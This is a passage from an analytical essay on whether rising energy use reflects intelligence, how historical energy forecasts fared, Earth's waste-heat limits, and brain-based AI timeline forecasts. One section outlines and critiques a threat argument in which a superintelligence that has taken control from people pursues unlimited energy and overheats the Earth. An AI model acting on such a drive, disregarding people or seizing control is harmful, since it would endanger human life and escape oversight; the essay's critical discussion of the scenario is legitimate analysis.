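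Comparisons between living species can't easily show which change came first. Isler and van Schaik link as much as 35% of the differences in primates' relative brain size to resting metabolism, but add that the influence could run the other way. A better diet could support a bigger brain, but having a bigger brain could also help an animal find better food. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, also point out that biologists usually test explanations of brain growth with correlations, which makes causes hard to establish.

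### Brains stopped growing, but energy use kept rising

Within the uncertainty, human brains are the same size as they were when our species was young, but energy use per person has risen. Cornélio and colleagues list a brain volume of 1,250 to 1,400 cubic centimetres for *Homo sapiens* 195,000 years ago. Aiello uses a modern brain of 1.3 kilograms and Herculano-Houzel one of 1.5 kilograms, or roughly 1,250 and 1,450 cubic centimetres. A brain that uses 516 kilocalories a day would have taken about an eighth of the 4,000 kilocalories that Morris estimates for a forager in 14,000 BCE, and about 1/450 of the energy used by an American in 2000.

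Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, and brains might have become better organised without becoming bigger. Such a change could matter over 195,000 years, but it can't plausibly explain the steep rise in energy use per person during the 20th century, when only about four generations were born. People did become better at reading, arithmetic and abstract problems over that century, but mainly because more of them went to school.

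So an increase in individuals' innate intelligence can't explain the historical rise in energy use. Anyone who argues from that history to machine intelligence has to say what did cause the rise, and whether machines would supply more of that cause.

Accumulated culture is one possible explanation for the rise in energy use. People learn techniques they could never have worked out alone, improve some of them and pass them on. A participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's case for this in *The Secret of Our Success*. Chimpanzees match or beat people on some tests of working memory and speed, but people are far better at copying others. The participant doubts that having a physics degree would help them much in making a stone tool from scratch. Culture fits the timing of the rise in energy use better than brain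 size does, because culture can keep accumulating while brains stay the same size.

Population size matters too, because more people have more ideas and more chances to preserve them. Henrich describes isolated groups that lost the ability to make complex things such as boats after their populations fell too low. Population is therefore hard to treat as a separate cause, because it has its effect partly by letting culture accumulate.

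The presence of coal can't by itself explain the sharp rise in energy use after 1800, for the same reason that an unchanged brain can't: both had been there all along. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that prices made the coal worth digging up, because British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour could make money in Britain when it would have lost money in most other places. Others give more weight to institutions that let inventors and investors keep their profits. Those probably helped, but England had a patent law from 1624, and by Morris's estimates energy use per person in north-west Europe was only about a fifth higher in 1800 than in 1700.

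Greater energy use may also have come first, and raised a society's ability to solve problems at least as much as that ability raised energy use. Once fuel did more of the work, fewer people had to farm, and more could become engineers, teachers or scientists. A larger food supply also kept more people alive, some of whom became inventors. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine to pump water out of mines. People then burned coal in engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the theory of how efficient they could be, in 1824, and those engines gave him something to explain.

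### The comparison with chimpanzees

The unchanged human brain is also a problem for a popular argument about AI. The argument is that people are more intelligent than chimpanzees or gorillas and have far more power over the world, so a machine more intelligent than people would have far more power than people. The Taipei Times (2024) gives a version with gorillas, in which humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to effective world domination".

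In a passage from *Better without AI* quoted in the same online discussion, the writer David Chapman replies that people had their large brains for hundreds of thousands of years without being more powerful than chimpanzees. He thinks powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that greater innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the gains of the industrial revolution. He seems right about the industrial revolution, but his claim about chimpanzees is too strong. Long before farming, people made fire, hunted large animals and settled places with very different climates, and chimpanzees did none of this.

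In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that people differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, and that both are "zero-to-one" differences. Going from no science to some science, or from using no energy outside the body to using hundreds of exajoules a year, can happen only once. A future machine could know more and use more energy, but it could not repeat that first step. Vinding adds that most of the leap happened between early humans and people today, through the exchange of knowledge between brains. He concludes that a single machine is unlikely to suddenly become far more capable than everyone else, but says this is no reason for complacency about AI.

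We can't infer from the zero-to-one argument how large later steps can be. Europeans in 1700 had language, writing, mathematics and technology that they kept improving, so by Vinding's test, everything since then has been a difference of degree. Yet energy use per person in the leading Western economies rose about sevenfold between 1700 and 2000, and almost everyone would call the industrial revolution a large change.

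Vinding also uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range above it. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, beginners start at around 300, Magnus Carlsen peaked at 2882 and estimates put perfect play at about 3600. Computers took more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion. This is good evidence against the idea that all people are bunched at one point on the scale. It is much weaker evidence about how far ability can extend beyond the best humans, because no chess player can do better than play without mistakes. Invention has no obvious limit like this, and Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one narrow example.

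The best reply in favor of intelligence as the cause is that it made culture possible. Chimpanzees live on the same planet as we do, with the same coal, but no amount of teaching would get one to build an engine. In the online discussion, another participant points out that early *Homo sapiens* already depended on food preparation methods they had to learn from each other, so they were probably better than other animals at passing on culture from the start. Culture also made intelligence more useful, and intelligence then produced more culture.

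Intelligence was therefore probably necessary for the rise in energy use, but that doesn't explain when the rise happened or how large it was. To make a prediction about AI, we would need to know whether more intelligence than necessary would have made the rise faster or larger. We can't learn that from this history, because the human brain didn't change during the rise.

The case that greater intelligence raised energy use is stronger if intelligence includes what societies can work out together. Societies have become better at solving problems, even though their members' brains are the same. A columnist in the Big Issue observes that no one person knows how to build a nuclear power station or an iPhone, yet organisations build both. Intelligence in this sense is still linked to energy use over the long run. But judging a society's collective intelligence by its engines and power stations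 would be circular, as with White's law. Literacy rates or the speed at which scientists share results would be better measures.

The collective version also weakens Vinding's appeal to culture. If human power came from many minds sharing what they know, the relevant comparison for AI is a large population of machines that have absorbed human writing, rather than one superior brain. Participants in the online discussion point out that software can copy itself in minutes, while an expert takes 20 to 30 years to train. That could make culture accumulate much faster, though it doesn't establish how much energy such a culture would use.

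### Why one history can't separate the causes

To measure the effect of intelligence on energy use, we would want to compare societies that differed in intelligence but were otherwise alike. We can't make this comparison from history. Every society in Morris's series consists of the same species, with the same kind of brain. The things that did change, such as population, knowledge, prices and fuel supplies, mostly rose together after 1800, and each helped the others to rise. Since then, industrial countries have also copied each other's machines and traded coal and oil, so we can't treat them as independent experiments.

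In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last Ice Age. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania. The regions rank in the same order by land area, and so roughly by how many people they could support. This supports the idea that population size matters to technological progress. But the comparison covers only a few regions, which also had different crops and animals, and it can't test the effect of intelligence because the people were the same species everywhere.

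Other animals don't help much either. The online discussion began with the complaint that the human-chimpanzee comparison is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them, so greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring control over other species. Neanderthals are the closest we have to a second case. Cornélio and colleagues put their brains at 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, as large as ours, and some of the earliest Neanderthals probably made the fires in Suffolk. They never developed farming or industry, but they died out well before any of our own ancestors developed either, so we can't tell whether they lacked the ability or the time.

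## What does the energy trend predict when it is extended, and how have such predictions fared?

A forecaster can extend the historical rise in energy use without knowing what caused it. People have made such forecasts for more than a century, so some are old enough to compare with what happened.

### Henry Adams and coal

The American historian Henry Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, measured progress by the world's coal output. He estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because better engines got three or four times as much power from each ton by 1900. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase, so the amount of coal must have risen 16- to 21-fold, or about 5% a year. Adams checked his rate against ocean steamers. A large one had 30,000 horsepower in 1905, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower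 for 1835, which he thought was accurate enough.

Adams expected the acceleration to continue. He pointed out that scientists of the 1850s had wrongly expected it to stop. If progress kept up its 19th-century pace, he wrote, Americans alive in 2000 would be able to control "unlimited power".

The prediction of "unlimited power" is too vague to score, but the predicted doubling every ten years can be checked. Ten doublings would have multiplied useful power by about 1,000 between 1900 and 2000. By Smil's estimates and later statistics, world energy use rose about ninefold, from 1.4 to 13 trillion watts. Engines and power stations also became more efficient, but even if their efficiency had kept rising as fast as Adams thought it did in the 19th century, useful power would have risen less than a hundredfold. At the predicted rate, a steamer of 2005 would have had 30 million horsepower, while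 the largest container ships have engines of around 100,000. American electricity generation did double about every ten years from 1950 to 1973, but then took almost thirty years to double again.

One problem was that Adams used coal to measure the growth of energy use. Coal was replacing wood, so it grew much faster than total energy use, which only about doubled in the 19th century. In *Is energy the god of progress?*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Helen Thompson describes other mistakes he made. He treated electricity as a new force, although a physicist friend had explained to him that a dynamo only helps to move the heat of coal from one place to another. He also missed the switch from coal to oil in naval ships. But Thompson credits him with seeing that societies risk disaster if they depend on energy without understanding it.

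Adams made a more precise forecast in an essay of 1909, later printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and assumed that the length of each, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before:

- the mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900
- the electric phase would last √300 years, or about 17.5, until 1917
- the "ethereal" phase would last √17.5 years, or about four, until 1921

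Thought would then reach "the limit of its possibilities". If the mechanical phase lasted 400 years instead, the end would come in about 2025.

Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, so 1921 clearly wasn't the limit. The later date falls in the middle of the AI boom, but that doesn't support the method, which can't work because its answer depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 is about 17.3, which gives 17.3 years, but the same period is three centuries, and √3 is about 1.73, which gives 173 years. If Adams had counted in centuries, his electric phase would have ended in 2073 and his ethereal phase in about 2205.

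### Kardashev and the forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s

The Kardashev scale began with a forecast too. In his 1964 paper, Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow by 1% a year and worked out when people would use as much power as the Sun gives off:

- the world used about 4 × 10^12 watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26, which is 10^14 times as much
- the natural logarithm of 10^14 is 32.2
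- 32.2 ÷ 0.01 = about 3,200 years

The same method gave him 5,800 years for energy use to match the power of the whole galaxy. This is impossible, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could reach most of its stars in that time. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that at 1% growth, a civilisation would have to spread faster than light after about 4,400 years to find enough new stars.

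Kardashev, a radio astronomer, wanted to know which civilisations could send signals strong enough for us to detect, and he called his estimates tentative. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, points out that Type I in Kardashev's 1964 paper meant a level of technology close to Earth's at the time. Later writers, including Sagan, raised it to something like the full energy supply of a planet. Humanity is already well past Type I by the 1964 figure.

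We can't check the 3,200-year prediction yet, but we can check the growth rate. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) converts Our World in Data's energy statistics into watts and gets 4.95 trillion for 1965 and 20.16 trillion for 2024, an average growth rate of 2.4% a year. Gurovich also notes that Kardashev's paper includes a second rate, 3% to 4% a year for the following sixty years, from a 1948 book by Putnam.

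Other scientists of the period assumed even faster growth. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that, at the current rate, the heat people produce would be comparable with the energy coming from the Sun in "less than two hundred years" (quoted in Balbi and Lingam, *Waste Heat and Habitability*, 2025). His estimate implies growth of at least 5% a year. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed 7% in 1975. The table applies each rate to the same starting point, the 4.95 trillion watts of 1965.

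| Forecast | Growth per year | World power in 2024, trillion watts |
|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's calculation | 1% | 9 |
| Putnam, low | 3% | 28 |
| Putnam, high | 4% | 50 |
| Budyko, implied minimum | 5% | 88 |
| Von Hoerner | 7% | 268 |
| What happened | 2.4% | 20 |

Budyko and von Hoerner took their growth rates from what was then recent data, and their predictions were far too high because growth slowed soon afterwards. Kardashev's prediction was too low because he chose a cautious rate.

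### Morris's projection to 2103

Morris extended a broader measure, the index he used to score societies for his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*. It combines energy capture with the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war and information technology. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he had wanted to know when the East would catch up with the West, and that extending both lines gave the year 2103. By then the score would have risen from about 900 points to about 5,000, compared with a rise of about 900 points since the end of the Ice Age.

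Morris says he projected the lines "linearly", but he can't have added the same number of points each year. Even if the whole 900-point rise since the Ice Age had happened in the 20th century, another century like it would bring the score to only about 1,800. Getting to 5,000 takes steady growth of about 1.7% a year, which is a straight line only on a logarithmic scale.

The energy use this implies depends on how we read the projection. Starting from Morris's figure of 230,000 kilocalories per person per day for the United States in 2000, there are at least three possibilities for 2103:

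- If energy capture rises in proportion to the whole index, it reaches about 1.28 million kilocalories, or 62,000 watts per person.
- If it quadruples, which Morris calls the easy way to read the projection, it reaches 920,000 kilocalories, or 45,000 watts.
- If it keeps growing at its own 20th-century rate, it reaches about 590,000 kilocalories, or 29,000 watts.

The last figure is the best guess at what the energy trend alone predicts. The other parts of the index grew faster than energy capture, so applying the index's growth to energy overstates how fast energy use grows. So far even the lowest figure looks too high. At the 20th-century rate, American energy use per person would have risen by about a fifth between 2000 and 2022, but it was lower in 2022 than at its peak in 1979.

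Morris doesn't treat the projection as a prediction. He says there is "everything to suggest" that the future won't be a linear continuation of the recent past, and that quadrupling everything misses the point. He adds that people in the 15th and 16th centuries also wrote about the future but mostly couldn't imagine which questions to ask.

Morris also describes a turkey that is fed every morning and eventually concludes that every morning will be fine, but is then killed for Thanksgiving. He takes this as a reason to look at the longest trends available and at the forces that drive or disrupt them, including those that caused the centuries-long declines in the historical record. The story is a much better reason to study the forces than to study long trends, because a longer record of feedings would only have made the turkey more confident. To predict its death, the turkey needed to know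 why the farmer was feeding it.

### Waste heat

Energy use can't grow forever on one planet. About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects about 30% and absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts. That is 6,000 times the 20 trillion watts that people use now. The natural logarithm of 6,000 is 8.7, and dividing it by the growth rate gives the time until people use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun:

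- at 1% a year, 870 years
- at 2%, 435 years
- at 3%, 290 years

Waste heat would stop growth sooner. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or runs a computer. The Earth has to radiate this heat into space along with the heat it gets from the Sun, and it can only radiate more by getting warmer. This warming is separate from the greenhouse effect and would happen even if nobody burned any fossil fuels. Balbi and Lingam put current waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7.

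Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple balance between heat coming in and heat going out:

ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

- ΔT is the warming
- T is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C)
- Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre
- A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, 0.3
- S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre

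The power of 1/4 appears because the heat a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. The lower one is warming of 6°C, because some ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of that size could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The upper one is an average surface temperature of about 330 kelvin, or 57°C, at which a planet could start to lose much of its water. Working backwards from each threshold to the power that would cause it, and starting from 20 trillion watts today, gives these dates:

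| Limit | Power, watts | Years at 1% | Years at 2% | Years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C of warming | 1.0 × 10^16 | 630 | 310 | 210 |
| Average temperature of 57°C | 8.8 × 10^16 | 840 | 420 | 280 |
| Energy use equals absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^17 | 870 | 435 | 290 |

A civilisation that reached Sagan's Type 1 level of power use on the Earth's surface with fusion or fossil fuels would warm the planet by about 6°C through waste heat alone.

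The formula treats the planet as a single surface and leaves out changes in clouds and ice. For 1.2 watts per square metre, it gives 0.36°C of warming, less than the 0.44 to 0.54°C in detailed climate simulations. But with exponential growth, errors of this kind don't change the dates much. Even if a given amount of energy use produced only a tenth of the heat, growth at 3% a year would make up the difference in about 77 years.

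Solar power helps because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. But panels are dark and absorb some light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add heat equal to 30% of the power they collect. Relying on them would postpone each threshold by about 120 years at 1% growth or 40 years at 3%, if there were enough sunlight to meet demand. Beaming in more power from panels in space would heat the Earth as much as any other new source.

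So the heat limit applies only to energy that people use on Earth. They could use much more elsewhere, but then the forecast depends on space travel as well as on growth.

### Two readings of the same sixty years

Two papers from April 2026 use Our World in Data statistics to study the same six decades of energy growth, and both find that Kardashev's 1% growth rate was too low. But they reach very different conclusions. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI to speed growth up, while Gurovich rejects the exponential model.

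Nachtrieb and Smith calculate an average growth rate of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, but don't test whether another kind of curve would fit better. They add a separate trend for AI, which they estimate used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, with its use growing by 15% a year. They expect AI's electricity use to equal all other electricity use by about 2050. This is a little early even on their own assumptions. If other electricity use keeps growing by 3% a year, the two become equal in about 2059.

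Their most alarming result is that 15% annual growth would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years. That calculation applies the 15% to all the energy the world uses, but AI uses only a tiny part of it. A 1.5% share of the world's electricity use, which is roughly 30,000 billion kilowatt-hours a year, is about 1.6 exajoules, compared with 633 exajoules for energy of all kinds. At 15% a year, AI would take about 40 years to reach today's world total, and only then would the 67 years begin. Over the full 107 years, its energy use would grow about nine-millionfold.

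Nachtrieb and Smith show how little a large fuel supply helps when energy use grows exponentially. They estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a possible fuel for fusion, holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the coal, oil, gas and uranium. At 15% growth, the deuterium would last about 150 years.

They also list things that might slow AI's growth, such as expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text to train on. They write that growth this fast makes historical precedents "nearly irrelevant", which is odd because their own paper extends a five-year trend by decades.

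Gurovich tests the shape of the energy trend using 60 annual figures from 1965 to 2024. An exponential fixed at 1% growth a year has squared errors more than a hundred times those of a straight line. When the growth rate is allowed to vary, the best-fitting exponential grows 2.01% a year. That exponential and a straight line rising by 0.244 trillion watts a year each account for 98.7% of the variation, and a statistical test shows no significant difference in how well they would predict new data.

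A straight line and an exponential can both fit because percentage growth has slowed. An extra 0.244 trillion watts was about 5% of the world's energy use in 1965 and only 1.2% in 2024. The best exponential has a lower growth rate than the 2.4% average between the first and last years because the fit depends most on the recent, larger figures, from when growth was slower.

Gurovich's statistics reject only the 1% rate of exponential growth, although the paper's subtitle claims a "statistical falsification" of exponential growth. Gurovich rules out continued growth at 2% on physical grounds, mainly waste heat. Gurovich also objects that steady exponential growth can't produce the years in which energy use fell, such as 2009 and 2020, but neither can a rising straight line, so this objection is no reason to prefer a straight line.

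The two curves soon separate when we extend them from the 2024 figure:

| Date | Straight line | Exponential at 2.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 26 trillion watts | 34 trillion watts |
| 2100 | 39 trillion watts | 93 trillion watts |
| Use equals the Sun's output | in 1.6 million billion years | in about 1,500 years |

The Sun would have burned out long before the first date in the last row. We can't determine from sixty years of data which curve to extend, and this seems a more important finding than the rejection of Kardashev's 1%. As Gurovich acknowledges, the data contain even less information than sixty independent figures would, because each year's growth tends to resemble the last.

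Gurovich proposes measuring civilisations by their energy use divided by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, rather than by power alone. Gurovich reasonably objects that power doesn't show what people accomplish with it. But between 2009 and 2024 energy use rose by about 30% while Bitcoin's computing rate grew by a factor of around 100 trillion, so almost all of the change in the new measure comes from Bitcoin.

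### Were the years after 1950 unusual?

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) suggest in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* that the idea of endless exponential growth is a generalisation from the "great acceleration" that began in the 1950s. They cite von Hoerner's 7% growth rate, which the data of his time supported, and note that growth has since slowed to about 2% and might eventually reach zero.

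The longer record partly supports them. World energy use grew by about 0.8% a year in the 19th century, 1.9% between 1900 and 1965, and 2.4% after that. So growth began before 1950, but a rate of 2% or more has lasted for only a few generations. *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, another post on the blog Do the Math, makes the stronger claim that the surge in fossil fuel use will end about as quickly as it began. That may be true, but total energy use would fall as well only if people failed to replace fossil fuels.

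In earlier work, Haqq-Misra and other colleagues developed ten scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now. Annual energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's to about 17,000 times as much, and in most of the scenarios it is between one and fifteen times today's. Only one scenario passes Type I, and it is the only one in which energy use grows by an average of about 1% a year for the whole thousand years. The scenarios show that researchers can describe a technologically advanced future in some detail without Kardashev's growth rate, but the share of scenarios that don't pass Type I isn't an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

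Haqq-Misra and colleagues add that AI might make technology so efficient that a civilisation could keep developing without using more and more energy. Computing has already become far more efficient. One commenter on *Running on Empty* (2021), the chapter in which Hall presents his Henry Adams curve, recalls a 1970 computer that used a kilowatt, and says that a machine running on a couple of AAA batteries can now do 10,000 times as much. The commenter doubts that this has done much for waitresses and truck drivers.

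### Would a superintelligence use energy up to the heat limit?

People who discuss the risks of AI sometimes say that a superintelligence would "boil the oceans". They don't get this by extending the energy trend. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would want as much energy as it could get, for computing or for building things.
2. It would have the technology to produce that energy, such as fusion power and machines that quickly build more machines.
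3. On Earth, waste heat would be the first limit it met.
4. So it would keep using more energy until the Earth was far too hot for people.

By Balbi and Lingam's formula, Earth's average surface temperature would reach 100°C if people used about 2.2 × 10^17 watts, or 11,000 times what they use now. On Nachtrieb and Smith's resource estimates, all the uranium would last about seven hours at that rate, and all the coal, oil and gas about a month. The argument therefore depends on either fusion, for which the deuterium in the oceans would last more than two million years, or a great deal of sunlight collected in space. People would die long before the oceans evaporated completely, which would take at least four centuries even at that power.

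One version of the argument relies on microscopic machines that would use 10 kilowatts per kilogram. Sixteen kilograms of them for each of ten billion people would use 1.6 × 10^15 watts, 80 times what the world uses now. By the same formula, this would warm the Earth by about 1°C, and boiling would take roughly 140 times more power. Some people in these discussions think that energy use could rise a thousandfold, enough for more than 10°C of warming, as early as the 2030s. For that to happen by the end of 2039, energy use would have to grow by more than 60% a year from 2026, far faster than it has ever grown.

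Fast growth might be possible if machines could build factories and power plants without people, and the historical trend can't rule this out, because people built everything it covers. However, a superintelligence with such technology would have a much better energy source than any on Earth in the Sun, which gives off about three billion times as much power as the Earth absorbs. Some people who accept that an AI could boil the oceans therefore doubt that it would be worth doing. They argue that an AI could move its industry into space, and that overheating the Earth first would speed this up by a few years at most, and perhaps by only days. That might still matter to an AI in a war or a race with a rival, but less so if the rivals could make agreements and keep them.

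The first premise is also doubtful, because it requires an AI that wants energy without limit and gives no weight to the people on Earth. Even an AI that had taken control from people might care slightly about what they wanted, and it would give up very little by leaving the planet habitable if it had the rest of the solar system to use.

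## Can the brain's use of energy or computation tell us when machines will match it?

We can extend the energy trend to estimate when energy use will reach a given level, but not when machines will match human intelligence. Arguments about that timing start from the brain, usually from the amount of computation it does. Moravec made such an argument in 1988, Kurzweil in 2001, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in much more detail, in 2020.

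### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec got his figure of 10^13 operations per second by scaling up from the retina, because neuroscientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, slightly earlier than he had forecast.

The estimate for the brain was rough, but Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec points out that computers were improving so fast that a thousandfold error would move the date by only about ten years.

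There was no human-level AI in 2010. Yudkowsky therefore counts Moravec's forecast as a failure, but commenters on his dialogue think he misread it. They quote Moravec's book *Mind Children*, which predicts the necessary computing power in $10 million supercomputers before 2010 and in $1,000 personal computers in 2030. Another passage puts "human equivalence" 40 years away, in 2028. The hardware came early again, since by 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could do 10^13 operations per second. If Moravec's forecast for intelligence was 2028, it's too early to call it wrong.

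Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that in 2023 and to be ten billion times more powerful than a brain by 2049, which would require computing power per dollar to double about every nine months. In 2023 the best graphics card for home computers cost about $1,600 and did roughly 8 × 10^13 ordinary floating-point operations per second, a few hundred times less than Kurzweil's figure. The gap is smaller at the lower precision that AI programs use, but Kurzweil's date for the hardware was still too early.

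### Cotra's six estimates

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety, asked Cotra to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, summarises her 169-page report. Unlike Moravec, she separated the computation needed to run a brain-like system from the much larger amount needed to train one. Her steps were roughly these:

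1. Estimate the brain's computation. It has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on about one signal per second, and each signal is worth about one FLOP, so the total is 10^15 FLOP per second. The plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17.
2. Multiply by ten, on the assumption that AI will use computation somewhat less efficiently than the brain does.
3. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a system of that size with the methods of 2020.
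4. Reduce that number over time as researchers find better algorithms. She assumed that it halves every two to three years.
5. Forecast the price of computation and the largest sum that anybody will spend on training one system.
6. Find the year in which the budget covers the cost.

Cotra had no single answer for step 3, so she used six and gave each a weight.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP to train | Weight |
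|---|---|---|
| A human childhood: 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution: 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP per second for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |

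The horizon is how long the system has to act before it learns whether it did well, which is about a second for playing a slot machine and perhaps ten years for starting a company. The evolution estimate treats every animal that ever lived as a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The weights add up to 90% because, as a commenter on Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) points out, Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

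In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected the most anyone spent on a single training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of about 1% of a country's GDP. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

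The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 10^17, but Alexander notes with some unease that four of the six lead to dates within twenty years of 2050. The dates are this close because improving algorithms, falling prices and growing budgets together halve the ratio of cost to budget about every nine months at Cotra's rates. A thousandfold error in the amount of computation therefore moves the date by about eight years, or twelve once spending hits the ceiling. When Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth and adjusted several other inputs, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

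### Yudkowsky's 20 watts

In December 2021 Yudkowsky replied with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thinks the method itself is broken, so a better choice of anchor can't rescue it. The central argument goes like this:

1. Suppose we can date human-level AI by asking when computers will have as much of some resource as the brain uses.
2. The brain uses energy as well as computation, about 20 watts of it, so the same reasoning should work for energy.
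3. Then human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.
4. Nobody believes this, because brains and computers use energy in such different ways.
5. Brains and computers use computation in very different ways too.
6. So we can't date human-level AI by matching the brain's computation either.

The brain's energy use can't tell us when machines will match it. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, used about 150,000 watts in 1945, far more than a brain uses, and that was ten years before anyone coined the term "artificial intelligence".

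The second step is the weakest, because a forecaster can rely on one resource without relying on all of them. A car needs both petrol and radiator water, but we can estimate how far it will go from the petrol and not from the water. To defend the computation version, a forecaster only has to show that computation is more closely related to intelligence than energy is.

The fifth step is a guess, as Yudkowsky more or less admits. We know how food becomes the chemical fuel that neurons burn and how current flows through a transistor, so we can see they have little in common. We know much less about how brains use computation. He argues that if we did know, we would find differences just as large, and that people take the comparison seriously only because they are ignorant of both sides. He may be right about the mechanisms, but systems that work differently can still need similar amounts of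 computation. Engineers could usefully rate steam engines in horsepower, for example, even though horses eat oats and steam engines burn coal.

In Yudkowsky's own account, the date when machines match the brain depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first of these. The requirement should fall as knowledge grows, and at some point the rising supply will meet it, but nobody can say when without the other two curves. Yudkowsky is confident that the requirement can fall below what the brain uses, because a fast machine that works in sequence can imitate many slow ones working side by side more easily than the reverse. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another.

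Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist takes its size as the anchor:

- the Moon is about 350,000 metres across (he is wrong by a factor of ten, which Alexander allows him)
- the largest ship of 1858, the *Great Eastern*, is about 200 metres long, so ships have to grow 1,750-fold
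- that takes 10.8 doublings, at about 18 years each
- 1858 + 194 = 2052

Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to reach Cotra's year. The scientist in his example mistakenly extrapolates a trend that is easy to measure, when spaceflight depends on the invention of the rocket.

### Does more computation make AI more capable?

Ships had grown for centuries without getting any closer to space, so the Victorian had no evidence that size helped. But AI systems had been getting better as developers gave them more computation, which is the main reason to treat computation differently from ship length and watts.

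Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, accepts the comparison with energy in his reply to Yudkowsky. He writes that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI got steadily better as it used more power, it had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and nobody had a better measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions and is the better measure, since the main use of extra power is to do more computing.

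Hardware efficiency determines how much computation a given amount of energy can support. At Frontier's 80 billion FLOP per joule, 20 watts supports 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per second, about 600 times less than Cotra's central estimate for the brain. The 20-watt forecast fails because machines differ so much in how much computation they perform per watt. A forecast based on computation would fail in the same way if algorithms differed greatly in how much intelligence they produce per FLOP.

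Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, thinks computation has mattered more than algorithms. In the top-voted comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he points out that the computation available to AI researchers has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour has grown by only a few. Much of the progress in software also depended on hardware, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and invent methods that only work at large scale.

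Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objects that a constant number of researchers still produces better and better algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in knowledge. She asks whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with any reasonable increase in computation. She also asks whether the simple chatbots of the 1960s could compete at any size with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. That rate implies that someone in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo used, which seems very unlikely.

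Mark Xu, another commenter, answers that extra computation helps each algorithm within a certain range and helps very little beyond it, and that new algorithms mostly extend this range. On this view, when more computation becomes available, researchers usually soon find a method that can use it, so computation still determines the pace of progress.

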